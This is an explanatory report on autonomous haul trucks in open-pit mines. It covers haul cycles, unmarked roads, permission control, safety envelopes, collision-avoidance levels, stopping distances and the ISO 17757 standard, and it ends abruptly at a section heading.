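# Safety of driverless haul trucks in open-pit mines: unmarked roads, standards and the prediction of other vehicles' paths

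## How driverless haulage works and how a mine differs from a public road

Autonomous haulage is the use of driverless trucks to carry ore and waste rock in open-pit mines, which are dug down from the surface instead of tunnelled. The Japanese manufacturer Komatsu brought the first commercial system to market in 2008 (Komatsu, 2026). In July 2026, GlobalData's *Development of Autonomous Trucks in the Global Mining Sector, 2026* (2026) counted 5,684 such trucks worldwide, including those that are ready to run without a driver but do not yet do so.

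The trucks run on haul roads, which a mine builds, usually without paving, and reroutes as the digging moves on. People drive water carts, graders, pickups and sometimes haul trucks on many of the same roads. A driverless truck could try to predict where a human driver will go over the next few seconds, as self-driving cars do in a city. Or the mine could keep driverless and human-driven vehicles apart, set fixed rules about who gives way, and have its driverless trucks stop when something is in front of them. Which of these a mine needs depends a good deal on the details of the work, beginning with what a truck does between loads.

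### One haul cycle

Before any truck arrives, drill rigs bore holes in the rock, and crews fill them with explosives and blast the rock loose. A shovel, which in a large mine is an excavator several storeys high, then loads the broken rock into trucks. Leung, Hill and Melkumyan (2023), in *Automation and AI Technology in Surface Mining*, describe what follows as the load-haul cycle.

In the sequence that *OpenMines* (2024) simulates, a driverless truck leaves its parking area, requests a destination from the dispatch software, joins the queue at a loading area and only then gets a particular shovel. Each shovel digs one type of ground, as *Digging for Decision Trees* (2024) explains, so the shovel determines whether the truck carries ore to a stockpile or waste to a waste dump. The dispatch software chooses which stockpile or dump, and under a flexible scheme it can change its choice after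 every loading and unloading. A pickup driver who saw a haul truck take the left fork on its last trip therefore knows little about where it will go on the next.

During loading, the gap between a truck and a shovel or excavator is often only centimetres, according to Teng, Li and colleagues (2024) in *Scenario Engineering for Autonomous Transportation*. Caterpillar (2025) says its trucks respond to a call from the shovel and move into position. An ordinary mining truck has a front and a rear, so this generally takes a U-turn or a switchback. The Chinese supplier EACON (2026) has put into service a cabless truck that drives in either direction and so avoids the manoeuvre.

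Once full, the truck typically climbs a ramp out of the pit while empty trucks come down the other side of the same road. Leung and colleagues report that the largest trucks carry 360 tonnes and weigh over 250 tonnes empty, so a loaded one can exceed 600 tonnes. Otsuki, Emmey and colleagues (2026) are adapting open-source driving software to a large dump truck for construction sites. In *Autoware in Construction*, they note that payload shifts the centre of gravity, that wheels slip on steep ground, and that hydraulic controls respond after a longer delay than those of a road vehicle.

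The ramp meets other haul roads at junctions without traffic lights. In many systems, the control software reserves the stretch of road ahead for one truck at a time (permission control), and a truck without a reservation waits.

At the dump the truck turns again, reverses towards the edge, raises its bed and lets the load slide out. Often a dozer works nearby, pushing rock over the edge and rebuilding the bank that keeps trucks from going over. The Government of British Columbia's *Weekly Summary of Reported Incidents* (2026) gives an example of how near the two can be. The exhaust of a driverless truck caught fire while the truck was dumping, and a dozer operator put the fire out.

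Then the truck drives back empty and gets a new assignment. Epiroc's *LinkOA delivers at scale* (2026) reports more than 1.2 million driverless cycles, 7 million kilometres and 300 million tonnes at Roy Hill, an iron-ore mine in the Pilbara region of Western Australia. The trucks repeat a short loop, averaging roughly six kilometres there and back and 250 tonnes per cycle.

### The parts of an autonomous haulage system

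An autonomous haulage system is everything that does the driver's job, and much of it is not on the truck.

A receiver works out the truck's position from navigation satellites, usually with corrections from a fixed ground station that cut the error from metres to centimetres. An inertial sensor, which measures acceleration and rotation, tracks the truck's movement between satellite fixes. A city car often needs only its position on a flat plane and its heading, but Otsuki and colleagues point out that on slopes and rough ground the software often needs height, pitch and roll as well.

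Lidar and radar detect what is around the truck. Lidar sends out laser pulses and times their echoes to build a three-dimensional cloud of points. Radar does much the same with radio waves, and its picture is coarser but less affected by dust. Both work in the dark, which matters because mines run through the night and cameras need light. Teng, Li and colleagues (2023), in *FusionPlanner*, call lidar indispensable for this reason. Much of the purpose of these sensors is to detect unexpected obstacles, such as a rock that has fallen off another truck or a pickup where none should be.

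An onboard computer turns position and sensor data into steering, throttle and brake commands. ForConstructionPros' *Caterpillar Minestar Command Enables Autonomous Hauling* describes trucks that keep a following distance and a safe speed, and that slow or stop when they detect an obstacle or are "anticipating an interaction". An interaction can be simply two planned routes crossing, so the phrase doesn't necessarily mean that the trucks predict what a human driver will do.

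The radio network carries assignments to the trucks and sends their positions back. Mines increasingly use the same network technology as mobile phones. *Epiroc and Ericsson team up to boost 5G connectivity in mining* (Mishra, 2026) reports a global agreement between the two companies to extend LTE and 5G coverage at mine sites. The network also links the trucks to manned vehicles. At Roy Hill, the driverless trucks communicate with the ancillary vehicles, which support haulage without carrying ore (Epiroc, 2025).

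The trucks follow routes on the digital map, which shows the roads, loading areas and dumps. Someone has to keep the map current. Leung and colleagues describe one method that builds the road map automatically from the satellite tracks of vehicles that have already driven there.

People supervise the trucks from a control room, which may be far from the mine. Roy Hill's is in Perth, some 1,100 kilometres away. At CiDi, a Chinese supplier, one operator can monitor around 100 trucks, according to a Reuters report in Mining Weekly, *China's CiDi eyes overseas sales of autonomous mining machines this year* (2026). At that ratio, operators cannot watch each truck for possible collisions. They can help a truck that has stopped, but avoiding a collision with a pickup depends on the software, the traffic rules and the pickup's driver.

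### What is harder than on a public road

On a city street, a self-driving car can use painted lines that mark where to drive, kerbs that mark the edge of the road, and signals that control who crosses first. A haul road has almost none of these. *UnsDrive* (Zeng, Song and colleagues, 2026) lists the lack of lane markings and kerbs among the reasons why driving software made for cities performs poorly in mines.

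Even the edge of the road is hard to find. It is often a bank of piled rock, and Teng and colleagues observe in *Scenario Engineering* that the bank and the driving surface consist of the same material, so a camera image shows no distinct boundary between them. Height is a better cue than colour, though not a clean one. Otsuki and colleagues tried a standard filter that sorts lidar points into ground and non-ground by slope and height. With one set of thresholds it took uneven ground for obstacles, and with another it took rocks for ground. A newer method did better in their comparison: it picked out a mannequin, a vehicle and some vegetation and left the rough ground alone. But a correct label still does not settle where the truck can drive. A vehicle may manage a rut 30 centimetres deep and should avoid a rock 30 centimetres high. (Their trials took place off-road with a construction truck,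 not in a working mine, but the dust, the earth roads and the type of vehicle are similar.)

The lack of lanes also makes other vehicles' paths harder to predict. On a street, a car in a left-turn lane will very probably turn left. On a wide, unmarked haul road, a pickup may keep to the edge, cut across to a parked excavator or pull up beside it, and nothing on the ground indicates which is most likely. Zeng and colleagues point out that, without lanes, the feasible paths for the truck itself fall into several distinct groups, and software that averages over them can produce a path that belongs to none. Predicting another vehicle's path presents the same problem.

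Digging determines the shape of a mine's intersections. Two haul roads may meet at a slant, or merge across open ground with no clear point where one of them begins. One of the roads may no longer exist a month later.

A map of a city street can stay accurate for a long time because the lanes rarely move, but a mine map needs frequent updates because machines dig, grade and dump all day. Otsuki and colleagues distinguish haul roads, which stay the same for days to weeks and which a truck can follow as a series of fixed points, from loading and dumping areas, which change continuously. The map is therefore least reliable at the shovel and the dump, where trucks work closest to machines with people in them.

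Dust comes from wind, tyres on dry soil, material spilling off moving trucks, loading and dumping, and engine exhaust. It hides vehicles from cameras and interferes with lidar, because a dense cloud nearby returns a strong echo. Otsuki and colleagues found that a lidar set to report the strongest echo mostly recorded the dust, while the same lidar set to report the last echo recorded more of the ground and the objects behind the dust. Brightness can also help separate dust from objects, because dust tends to return a faint signal. In one trial, a mannequin and some traffic cones behind the cloud were bright enough that the software could discard faint points and keep the rest. The brightness threshold differs between lidar models, so a truck with several models needs a separate setting for each. These results are promising, but they come from a few field trials and do not give a rate at which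 the method would miss a person.

Dust blocks the view only temporarily. Zeng and colleagues stress that pit walls, ramps and stockpiles also hide large parts of a mine, and that software should treat this hidden ground as unknown, not empty. Some learned planners do this, but so far mainly in simulation. Software can predict a vehicle's path only if something has detected the vehicle. The truck's own sensors cannot detect a pickup behind a stockpile, so the pickup's position can reach the truck only over the radio network, and only if the pickup has a working transmitter.

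A haul truck's body creates blind spots, mud settles on its sensors, and strong vibration degrades its inertial measurements. Detection software trained on city streets may also recognise only the objects common there. The standard lidar model that Otsuki and colleagues started from has five object classes: cars, trucks, buses, bicycles and pedestrians. It has no classes for dozers, berms (the banks along a road) or loose rocks. Mistakes are also more dangerous than on a street. A loaded truck of 600 tonnes has about 300 times the mass of a two-tonne pickup, so a misjudgement that would cause only minor damage between two cars at low speed can crush the pickup.

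### What is easier

A mine has one owner or operator, who can change the environment to suit the machine. *Autonomous vehicles may become mainstream in mines before they do* (Nordqvist, 2026) lists the advantages: the operator controls the roads, traffic rules, loading areas and dumps; routes repeat and are well suited to detailed mapping; entry is restricted; and workers can learn rules written around the driverless system. A city can do very little of this. It cannot require every cyclist to carry a transmitter, or close a road for an hour because a truck has lost its radio link.

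A mine also has a small, known set of vehicles. Both papers by Teng and colleagues count this as a difficulty because it gives software fewer distinctive features to learn from. It seems to me to help safety more than it hurts, because the mine can keep a list of every vehicle on site and fit equipment to each.

Open ground helps with positioning. Satellite signals fail in tunnels and between tall buildings, but Otsuki and colleagues rate them as generally reliable under an open sky. *OpenMines* also lists good lighting as a favourable condition, though daylight is available for only about half of each day.

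Most of these advantages come from how the mine is organised, and they last only as long as people follow its procedures. Training makes drivers more predictable, but a tired driver can still take the wrong fork. Mines do have traffic rules, often strict ones, so Zeng and colleagues go too far when they list such rules among the things a mine lacks. However, there is no guarantee that the driver in front of a driverless truck is following them.

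### Who still drives in the mine, and where

Removing every driver would end encounters between driverless trucks and manned vehicles, and suppliers are automating more types of machine. Komatsu offers driverless water trucks, which wet the roads to keep the dust down, and says one reason is to reduce encounters with manned equipment. Caterpillar's *Cat® MineStar™ Command for hauling manages the autonomous ecosystem* also describes a driverless water truck. CiDi told Reuters that it expected to have machines for handling explosives in the third quarter of 2026 and drilling robots early in 2027. Its haulage system already includes a station for operating excavators remotely.

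Several groups of people remain:

- Grader and dozer operators repair the road surface, clear spilled rock and shape the dump. The job differs each time, and it often lies in the path of the trucks.
- Shovel and loader operators work beside the trucks all shift, except where the mine runs those machines remotely.
- Mechanics, refuelling crews, surveyors and supervisors come and go in pickups and service trucks. A driverless truck that breaks down on a ramp stays there until somebody drives out to it.
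- Haul-truck drivers stay on where a mine has converted only part of its fleet or brings in contractors.

Automation can thin out the first two groups. The third is harder, because more machines without drivers still means machines that need repair.

Mines differ in how they let these people share the ground with the trucks. Usually, a mine sets up an autonomous area, where driverless machines operate and entry is controlled. In a fully separated area, manned vehicles stay out while the trucks are running. Pickups have their own roads, and when a grader has to come in, the trucks stop or take another route. This removes the need to predict human drivers' paths. Separation requires extra roads and causes delays, and it is hardest to maintain at the shovel and the dump, where manned machines and trucks have to meet.

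In mixed traffic, driverless trucks and manned vehicles use the same roads. Yicai Global's *UK's MMD Allies With CiDi to Bring Chinese Firm's Autonomous Haulage System* describes an open-pit coal mine in northwest China where, within two months of the start of trials in early 2024, 56 driverless trucks were operating alongside roughly 500 manned vehicles. These figures cover the whole mine, and fewer than 500 manned vehicles may have met a driverless truck on any given shift, but keeping so many vehicles off the trucks' roads would take a lot of work. Smaller sites are also adopting the technology. Caterpillar (2026) has agreed to automate the haul trucks at a limestone quarry in Michigan, with related systems for the loaders and the manned equipment.

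### Deployment in late 2026

China has most of the world's driverless haul trucks. Mining Technology, citing GlobalData, reports that China's fleet grew from 562 trucks in 2024 to 2,090 in July 2025. A year later GlobalData counted 3,843, about two-thirds of the world total. Australia, Canada and Chile come next, with 1,024, 344 and 208 trucks respectively in July 2025. Brazil and the United States have smaller fleets. Krishnan reports in the trade magazine Skillings that Vale's Salobo copper mine in Brazil has 19 driverless Komatsu trucks.

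GlobalData ranks China's Tonly and LGMG first and second among truck makers, ahead of Komatsu and Caterpillar. The suppliers' own totals are harder to compare because each counts something different. Komatsu commissioned its 1,000th driverless truck of the largest class in April 2026, at a gold mine in Nevada. Caterpillar had 690 in operation at the end of 2024 and wants more than 2,000 by 2030, according to International Mining's *Caterpillar sets out to hit over 2,000 autonomous mining trucks by 2030* (2025). EACON says it has delivered more than 3,000, Skillings reports. CiDi had a fleet of more than 1,700 vehicles at 30 quarries and coal mines in July 2026, according to the Reuters report in Mining Weekly, and had shipped more than 1,900 by August, according to *CiDi reports 1,900 autonomous mining trucks shipped as deployment scales* (Gonzalez, 2026).

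EACON's and CiDi's totals add up to about 4,900 trucks, a thousand more than GlobalData's count for all of China. Some of those trucks are abroad. Others may have left the factory but not yet started work, or may be at sites that GlobalData does not track. Adding suppliers' totals to truck makers' totals could also count some trucks twice, because CiDi leaves manufacturing to partner companies.

Roy Hill is a single mine that converted the trucks it already had. Epiroc and the mine's owner, Hancock Iron Ore, finished converting 78 of them by January 2026, and by November the fleet had moved more than 500 million tonnes, according to The Construction Index's *Autonomous trucks haul half a billion tonnes* (2026).

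The share of haul trucks that are driverless matters more for safety than the total number. At Rio Tinto's iron-ore mines in Western Australia the share is about 90%, Nordqvist reports, so a driverless truck there mostly meets other driverless trucks. China has the most driverless trucks of any country, but they make up only roughly 10% of its haul trucks, according to the figure in Mining Weekly.

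## How trucks are kept apart from other vehicles today

A mine that runs driverless trucks near people combines several safeguards. They range from a gate on the access road, which works long before two vehicles meet, to the truck's brakes, which work in the last few seconds. Nearly all of them control the truck more tightly than they control human drivers, because software can reroute or stop a driverless truck but can only warn the driver in most manned vehicles.

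### Gates and separate roads

The most basic safeguard is control over who enters the autonomous area. Haight and Burgess-Limerick (2023) reviewed incident records and visited ten mines in Australia, Chile, Sweden and the United States for NIOSH, the US government's research institute for workplace safety. Their report, *Automation Experience with a Global Perspective*, describes the rule at BHP's Jimblebar iron-ore mine in Western Australia, where a vehicle without the system's positioning equipment may enter only with an escort vehicle that has it. The vehicle without the equipment depends on its escort, and on one occasion the escort broke down. The researchers also heard of a service vehicle that drove through an autonomous area without an escort.

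People can also close off part of the area. At Jimblebar, someone in a light vehicle, such as a pickup, locks an active digging area in the software to keep the trucks out. Trucks drove into some of these areas because people had forgotten to lock them or had not pressed the button properly. Separation depends heavily on people following procedure, but requires almost no assumptions about how they drive.

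Most of the early adopters kept human-driven haul trucks away from driverless ones, according to Haight and Burgess-Limerick, while newer installations mix them. One new Australian coal mine uses driverless trucks for the rock above the coal and human-driven trucks for the coal. The two fleets use different excavators and dumps but share the main haul roads. This separation is sensible because the digital map is least reliable at the excavators and dumps. Another mine is running a mixed fleet while it converts 82 trucks, and its control software treats the human-driven haul trucks as if they were driverless. This can work only if their drivers follow the routes they are assigned.

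### Permission control

On shared roads, the control system has to stop two trucks from arriving at the same place at once. Hamada and Saito, two engineers at Hitachi Construction Machinery, described in 2018 how their company does this with permission control, a technique from the railways. (Mining Magazine notes that Hitachi also supplies traffic control for bullet trains.)

The control system divides each route into sections and lets only one truck into a section at a time. A truck drives through its section without contacting the control system until it nears the end, when it requests the next section. It carries on if the system grants the request and otherwise waits. If two routes merge and truck A already holds the section where they meet, the system refuses truck B's request for that section, so the two cannot collide there.

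Permission control needs no forecasting, because the control system assigned both routes. It also uses less radio capacity. Hamada and Saito estimate that it can handle 175 vehicles under given radio conditions, compared with 102 for a method that needs frequent position updates. They assume 2.5 manned vehicles for every driverless truck. The mixed-traffic coal mine in northwest China had about nine manned vehicles per driverless truck, so reports from manned vehicles would take up far more of the radio traffic there. Hitachi tried the system with three real trucks and a number of simulated ones at an Australian coal mine. The trials showed that the system's functions work, but were much too small to show how often they fail.

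Right-of-way rules need not reduce production much when every truck is driverless. In *Intersection traffic strategy of unmanned truck in open pit coalmines*, Cai, Luan and colleagues (2024) simulated driverless trucks that coordinate at junctions. Once the average gap between trucks reached three times the safe distance where roads cross, or four times where they merge, the junction could carry nearly as many trucks as it would without conflicts. If the safe distance is 50 metres, the gap at a crossing would be 150 metres, or one truck every 13 to 14 seconds at 40 km/h. Many haul roads carry less traffic than that, although trucks bunch up behind a slow one.

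Hitachi does not reserve sections for pickups because they have no assigned routes, so the control system cannot determine which sections to reserve.

### Safety envelopes and the forecast inside them

Every manned vehicle in Hitachi's system carries a satellite receiver and a radio that reports its position. The control system places a safety envelope, which Hamada and Saito call a buffer area, in front of the vehicle. When the envelope overlaps a section assigned to a driverless truck, a display in the manned vehicle shows a warning and the control system orders the truck to slow down or stop.

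Placing the envelope in front of the vehicle relies on a simple forecast that the vehicle will continue in the direction it is facing. Lengthening the envelope with speed adds the assumption that the vehicle will keep its speed. For a pickup, an envelope that covers the next five seconds is 28 metres long at 20 km/h and 56 metres at 40 km/h.

The forecast is accurate on a straight ramp but poor at a junction. If a pickup travelling at 20 km/h begins a turn with a radius of 20 metres, three seconds later it is about 6.5 metres to the side of where a straight-line forecast would put it, which on a marked road would be enough to place it in another lane. The forecast can also make a truck brake unnecessarily. Even if the pickup's driver intends to stop at the junction, the forecast envelope extends across it until the pickup slows down, and a truck may brake in response.

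Engineers can account for the pickup's turns by widening the envelope to contain every path the pickup could physically take. At an open, unmarked junction, the envelope soon covers most of the ground, and trucks would stop whenever a pickup came near. One way to shrink it is learned prediction, in which software uses recorded driving to estimate which paths are likely. A mine can also keep the envelope simple and rely on the pickup's driver to stay clear of the truck.

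### Displays in the cab

To keep clear of a driverless truck, the driver of a manned vehicle has to know where the truck is going. Hitachi's display shows the sections that the control system has allocated to driverless trucks. Incident reports from Western Australia describe a similar "permission line", which shows the truck's assigned path on a screen in the manned vehicle. In a sense, the mine leaves prediction to the human driver but makes it much easier, because the truck normally follows the path shown.

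The arrangement depends on the driver looking at the screen at the right moment, reading it correctly and then giving way. Haight and Burgess-Limerick collected cases in which one of these steps failed. One driver approaching a junction could not find the truck's permission line and zoomed out to look for it. By then the two vehicles were entering the junction, and they stopped 5 to 10 metres apart. Another driver was concentrating on a screen mounted between the front seats, outside the normal field of view, and stopped about 4 metres from a truck. A display also did not prevent a 2014 collision between a driverless truck and a water cart, whose driver was not fully aware of the truck's intended path.

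A correct display can change faster than people expect. At Jimblebar, the software could move a truck's lane from one side of an excavator to the other. Dozer operators cleaning up around the excavator were then surprised by trucks coming into their work area, unless they happened to be watching the screen, which takes their attention off the blade.

Some drivers may also rely on the truck to stop. In one case, a light vehicle failed to give way and passed less than 10 metres from a truck that was braking for it. Haight and Burgess-Limerick think the driver more likely trusted the truck to stop than failed to notice it. Their interpretation rests on a short incident summary, but it suggests that some people may drive less carefully around trucks as the trucks become more reliable at stopping.

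### Onboard detection and lost communication

The truck's own radar and lidar can detect another vehicle without a transmitter on that vehicle or any action by its driver. They can prevent a collision only if they have a clear view of the vehicle and the truck has enough room to stop.

At Jimblebar between 2014 and 2018, the trucks could not distinguish between a tumbleweed, a road divider and a vehicle without positioning equipment. The safe response is to brake for all three, but some trucks slid out of their lanes when they braked for a suddenly detected object. Construction-truck trials by Otsuki and colleagues suggest that newer software is better at separating objects from rough ground. Haight and Burgess-Limerick also heard that detection was ineffective in reverse and that trucks had hit obstacles behind them. This is a serious weakness at the dump, where trucks reverse close to dozers.

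It is still unclear how well the sensors work in bad conditions. Ede, Pekarski and colleagues are developing a safety control system for mixed traffic that relies heavily on such sensors. In *Safety Requirements for Mixed-Traffic Operation of Autonomous Haulage Systems in Surface Mining*, they say that the effect of mine conditions on detection is not fully understood and that there is no standard way to test it. To fill these gaps, they have put sensors on a fixed stand in a German quartz-sand pit and are studying them year-round.

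Trucks also stop when they lose radio contact. Under permission control, a truck that gets no reply to its request has no permission to enter the next section, so it halts at the end of the one it holds. Until then, it cannot receive an order to stop for a pickup, because the control system sends that order over the same radio. A truck that loses its link in the middle of a section must therefore either stop immediately or rely on its own sensors for the rest of the section.

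Jimblebar's trucks stopped immediately. That closed the gap but created another hazard, because these sudden stops frequently took the trucks out of their lanes.

### The nine control levels

The Earth Moving Equipment Safety Round Table, an industry group, arranges safeguards against vehicle collisions in nine levels, which it developed for vehicles with drivers. Verster, Roux and colleagues explain in *A digital twin framework to support vehicle interaction risk management* who has to act at the higher levels. OpenAutonomy's *EMESRT Level 9 in an Autonomous World* (2025) describes how quickly each one works.

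- Levels 1 to 3 are about design: the layout of the site, the separation of vehicles and the traffic procedures. A mine sets most of this up long before a shift begins.
- Levels 4 to 6 are about the people who drive. The mine checks that they have the right training and access rights, that they are fit to work, and that they stay alert and follow the rules during the shift.
- Level 7 makes the driver aware of what is nearby, with mirrors, cameras or a display. It works over minutes.
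- Level 8 warns the driver about a particular danger and may say what to do about it. The driver has seconds to respond and decides whether to follow the advice.
- Level 9 slows or stops the vehicle without waiting for the driver. The response time is in milliseconds, though this is only the time before braking starts.

A cab display of reserved sections belongs at level 7 and Hitachi's overlap warning at level 8. The order that stops the truck is harder to classify because it resembles level 9, but one vehicle's position triggers another vehicle's braking.

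Verster and colleagues also match levels 7 to 9 to three stages of situational awareness: perceiving the surroundings, understanding them and predicting what will happen next. If they are right, automatic braking already depends on some sort of prediction, even if it only extends a vehicle's path in a straight line.

A driverless truck has no driver to train or warn, although levels 4 to 8 still apply to everyone driving nearby. OpenAutonomy argues that level 9 on such a truck should be an independent layer, often with its own sensors and logic, that brakes the truck if the main driving software makes a mistake. A mine could buy this layer from a different supplier, because the standard ISO 21815 covers how collision-avoidance equipment connects to a machine. The independence helps only if the two layers fail for different reasons, since two lidars in the same dust cloud may both miss the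 same pickup.

### Braking a manned truck automatically

Level 9 systems also exist for trucks with drivers. If the driver does not respond to the warnings, the system reduces speed or stops the truck. According to Verster and colleagues, it gives control back when the driver acts to avoid the danger, or allows a reset after it has stopped the truck. In September 2026, the measurement-technology company Hexagon launched a new version of its Vehicle Intervention System worldwide (Arnoldi, 2026, *Tech company Hexagon launches autonomous vehicle intervention system at global scale*). The company's warning system, which connects to it, can detect vehicles up to 500 metres away, according to Creamer Media's *Driving mining safety to new heights*.

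That range usually leaves plenty of time to brake, since two trucks approaching each other, each travelling at 40 km/h, take about 22 seconds to close a gap of 500 metres. Knowing when to brake is harder. Trucks pass each other on ramps all day, and OpenAutonomy points out that stopping them every time would ruin productivity. Suppliers therefore adjust the braking threshold to the situation, for example at places where trucks regularly pass. But the system still has to estimate whether one of the trucks is about to leave its side of the road in order to tell an ordinary pass from the start of a head-on collision.

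Automatic braking would remove the need to assume that a human driver will react to a warning, which is one of the weakest assumptions in mixed traffic. It helps only in vehicles fitted with it, and a visiting contractor's pickup may not have it.

### How long a truck takes to stop

All of these systems depend on the truck being able to stop in time. Suppose it is travelling at 40 km/h (11.1 m/s) and brakes steadily at 1.5 m/s² on level ground. The stopping time is the speed divided by the braking rate, or 7.4 seconds. The stopping distance is the speed squared divided by twice the braking rate, or about 41 metres. Each second of delay in detection, radio or hydraulics before the brakes take hold adds 11 metres, so with a two-second delay the truck needs 63 metres.

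The braking rate of 1.5 m/s² is a simulation parameter, not a measurement of a particular truck. The other rows below keep the same speed, change one or two conditions at a time, and leave out any delay.

| Condition | Net braking rate | Distance | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level road | 1.5 m/s² | 41 m | 7.4 s |
| Up a 10% slope | 2.5 m/s² | 25 m | 4.5 s |
| Down a 10% slope | 0.5 m/s² | 118 m | 21 s |
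| Level road, 2.4 times the mass, same brake force | 0.6 m/s² | 100 m | 18 s |
| Level road, very slippery (friction coefficient 0.1) | 1.0 m/s² | 63 m | 11 s |
| Down a 10% slope, very slippery | 0 | does not stop | n/a |

For every 10% of gradient, gravity adds about 1 m/s² to a truck's deceleration uphill and subtracts the same amount downhill. On a 10% descent, that cancels two-thirds of the braking in this example. A truck with stronger brakes would lose a smaller share, but gravity would still reduce its braking.

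A loaded truck slows less quickly than an empty one when the brakes, rather than the tyres' grip, limit the braking force. The largest trucks weigh about 2.4 times as much full as empty, so brakes that could slow an empty truck at 1.5 m/s² would slow a full one at only 0.6 m/s². When grip sets the limit, load makes little difference, because a heavier truck also presses harder on the road. Trucks going downhill are usually empty, so they need less braking force.

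Water reduces grip, which limits braking however good the brakes are. A friction coefficient of 0.1 is extreme, and most wet haul roads probably have a higher one. But as the last row shows, a truck going downhill cannot slow at all when the friction coefficient is no greater than the gradient.

Real trucks can brake harder than 1.5 m/s² and still lose control. Haight and Burgess-Limerick quote a 2017 report of an empty driverless truck that lost traction at 47 km/h on a curved ramp with too much water on it and a slope of 7 degrees, or about 12%. The truck slowed to 9 km/h in around five seconds, or roughly 2 m/s², then left its path, braked as hard as it could and slid into the bank at the side. Its distance from other vehicles was not the problem. A truck that slides sideways needs free space beside it as well as ahead, and a straight-line calculation leaves out the space beside it.

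The same arithmetic gives how far ahead the software would have to predict a pickup's path. Without braking, a truck 41 metres from a junction would reach it in 3.7 seconds. If the truck needs those 41 metres to stop, the software has to determine whether a pickup will be in the way at least 3.7 seconds ahead, plus any delay. On the 10% descent, it has to do so more than 10 seconds ahead. If an oncoming pickup keeps going at 40 km/h while the truck brakes, it covers 82 metres, so the two vehicles need to be at least 123 metres apart when braking begins.

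Under permission control, the figures determine how late a truck can request its next section. If a reply takes two seconds, the truck has to send the request at least 63 metres before the end of its current section on level ground, and about 140 metres before it on the descent. Otherwise it has to start slowing down before the reply arrives.

### Are separation and stopping enough?

There is a good case for relying on the current measures. Engineers can test whether the control system ever reserves the same section of road for two trucks, but they have no such test for what a tired pickup driver will do next. When part of the system fails, the truck usually stops, which is nearly always safe on a dry, level road. The mine can also redesign dangerous junctions. One of the near misses with a display happened at a Y-shaped junction that broke the site's own traffic plan, and the mine was already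 rebuilding it as a T. Lower speeds also shorten the stopping distance. At 20 km/h, the truck in the example stops in about 10 metres instead of 41.

The record so far supports this view. Haight and Burgess-Limerick judge that the overall collision risk with driverless haul trucks appears to be about a tenth of that with human-driven ones. Taking the drivers out of the haul trucks removes many human decisions, which could explain the lower risk without better prediction of human drivers.

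However, needless stops reduce production and can be dangerous on a wet ramp. The system also depends on every manned vehicle reporting its position continuously. In 2018, a worker manually restarted a stopped driverless truck and drove it up a ramp while another driverless truck was passing. The first truck was not yet broadcasting its position, and the two collided, even though each component had worked as intended.

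Reliance on the drivers of manned vehicles is the hardest weakness to reduce. In Western Australia's records from 2010 to May 2021, the most common kind of incident with driverless trucks was a manned vehicle, such as a dozer or a pickup, crossing a truck's permission line. The vehicles collided in seven of the 18 cases. Junctions are a likely place for this to happen, and the simulation in *A Simulation-Based Risk Assessment Model for Comparative Analysis of Collisions* (Goli, Moniri-Morad and colleagues, 2025) also places the high-risk areas at busy intersections.

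A forecast of the driver's path could help in some of these cases, depending on how the mine used it. The software could keep every stop that the simple envelope requires and add a stop when a forecast shows a pickup about to turn across the truck's path. A wrong forecast would then cause at most an unnecessary stop, with the usual risk of a slide. Using the forecast to cancel stops when the pickup will probably turn away would recover lost production, but a wrong forecast could then lead to a collision between a 600-tonne truck and a pickup.

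## International standards and industry guidelines

International standards leave suppliers and mines to decide whether a driverless truck should predict where a human driver will go. They cover stopping the truck, entry to the autonomous area and the reliability of the electronics in much more detail.

The main standard is ISO 17757, *Earth-moving machinery and mining* (2019), from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). It covers driverless and partly driverless machines, on the surface and underground, and the software, radio networks and other infrastructure they depend on. It excludes remote control and single automatic features such as traction control, unless a driverless system uses those features. Compliance is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it.

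ISO's committee on earth-moving machinery produced the first edition of *Earth-moving machinery and mining* (2017). The mining industry contributed through the Global Mining Guidelines Group, an industry association, and a Western Australian working group on autonomous machines. In International Mining's *ISO discusses its new standard for autonomy in mining*, Dan Roley, a former chair of the committee, justified a shared standard on the grounds that a mine uses machines from many companies and countries, and they have to work together safely.

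ISO withdrew that edition in July 2019, when the second replaced it. The second edition has the same chapters in the same order, plus a short one on conformity assessment. It is 11 pages longer, and nearly all of the extra length is a form for checking a system against the requirements. The changes in the chapter on communication look small but useful. The 2017 edition had two sections called "Communication security", which ISO renamed "Communication integrity" and "Cyber security". These are different problems, because a garbled position report can cause a collision even when nobody has attacked the system.

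In October 2020, Burgess Limerick (2020) reported that the working group wanted ideas for a revision. ISO reviewed the 2019 second edition in 2024 and confirmed it, and iTeh Standards' page about the working group, *ISO/TC 127/SC 2/WG 22*, lists no third edition. The current text therefore predates most of the world's driverless haul trucks.

### What the supplier and the mine each have to do

ISO 17757 divides responsibility between two main parties, the system integrator and the site manager. The 2017 edition defines the system integrator as the entity that designs, installs and sets up the driverless system. The site manager runs the whole work site and has overall responsibility for its operators. The integrator need not be the company that built the truck, which matters at mines such as Roy Hill that converted trucks they already had.

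The standard requires a documented risk assessment that follows ISO 12100, the general standard for machine safety. Under ISO 12100, engineers list the hazards, estimate how likely and how severe the harm is, and reduce the risk. They start with the design, then add safeguards, and use warnings and instructions only for the risk that remains. At a junction where pickups cross the trucks' route, they would therefore consider a separate road first, then automatic braking, then a sign.

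ISO 17757 requires the assessment to bring every identified risk down to an acceptable level, but "acceptable" can be read in different ways. Tiusanen, Malm and Ronkainen (2020), in *An overview of current safety requirements for autonomous machines*, ask whether the benchmark should be the present risk with human drivers or no tolerance of harm. No system meets the second benchmark, but today's systems easily meet the first if Haight and Burgess-Limerick are right that driverless haul trucks have about a tenth of the collision risk of human-driven ones.

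Tiusanen and colleagues also found that most standards for autonomous machines address manufacturers and neglect responsibilities at the work site. They describe ISO 17757 as moving away from this, because its risk assessment covers the whole system in its actual surroundings. The standard has chapters on site procedures, incident recording, commissioning and training. However, its annexes on site planning, access control, change management and supervision are only informative, meaning that a company can comply with the standard without following them. Several of the failures at Jimblebar, such as forgetting to lock a digging area, involved this kind of site practice.

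### Who may enter the autonomous area

ISO allows either a physical barrier or an electronic system to control entry to the autonomous area. According to Tiusanen and colleagues, ISO 17757 permits people and manned machines to work in the area at the same time as driverless ones, provided the system monitors them. Jimblebar's escort rule follows the same logic. Monitoring gives the control system a pickup's current position but does not predict where the pickup will go next.

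Tiusanen and colleagues identify three safety concepts in the standards for different kinds of machine. The first relies on the machine's own sensors and suits indoor work. The second isolates the machines and controls access to their area. The third relies mainly on an operator to understand the situation and react correctly. A mine with mixed traffic uses all three at once, but the third depends on the driver of a nearby pickup instead of an operator in the haul truck.

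### Stopping, sensing and situational awareness

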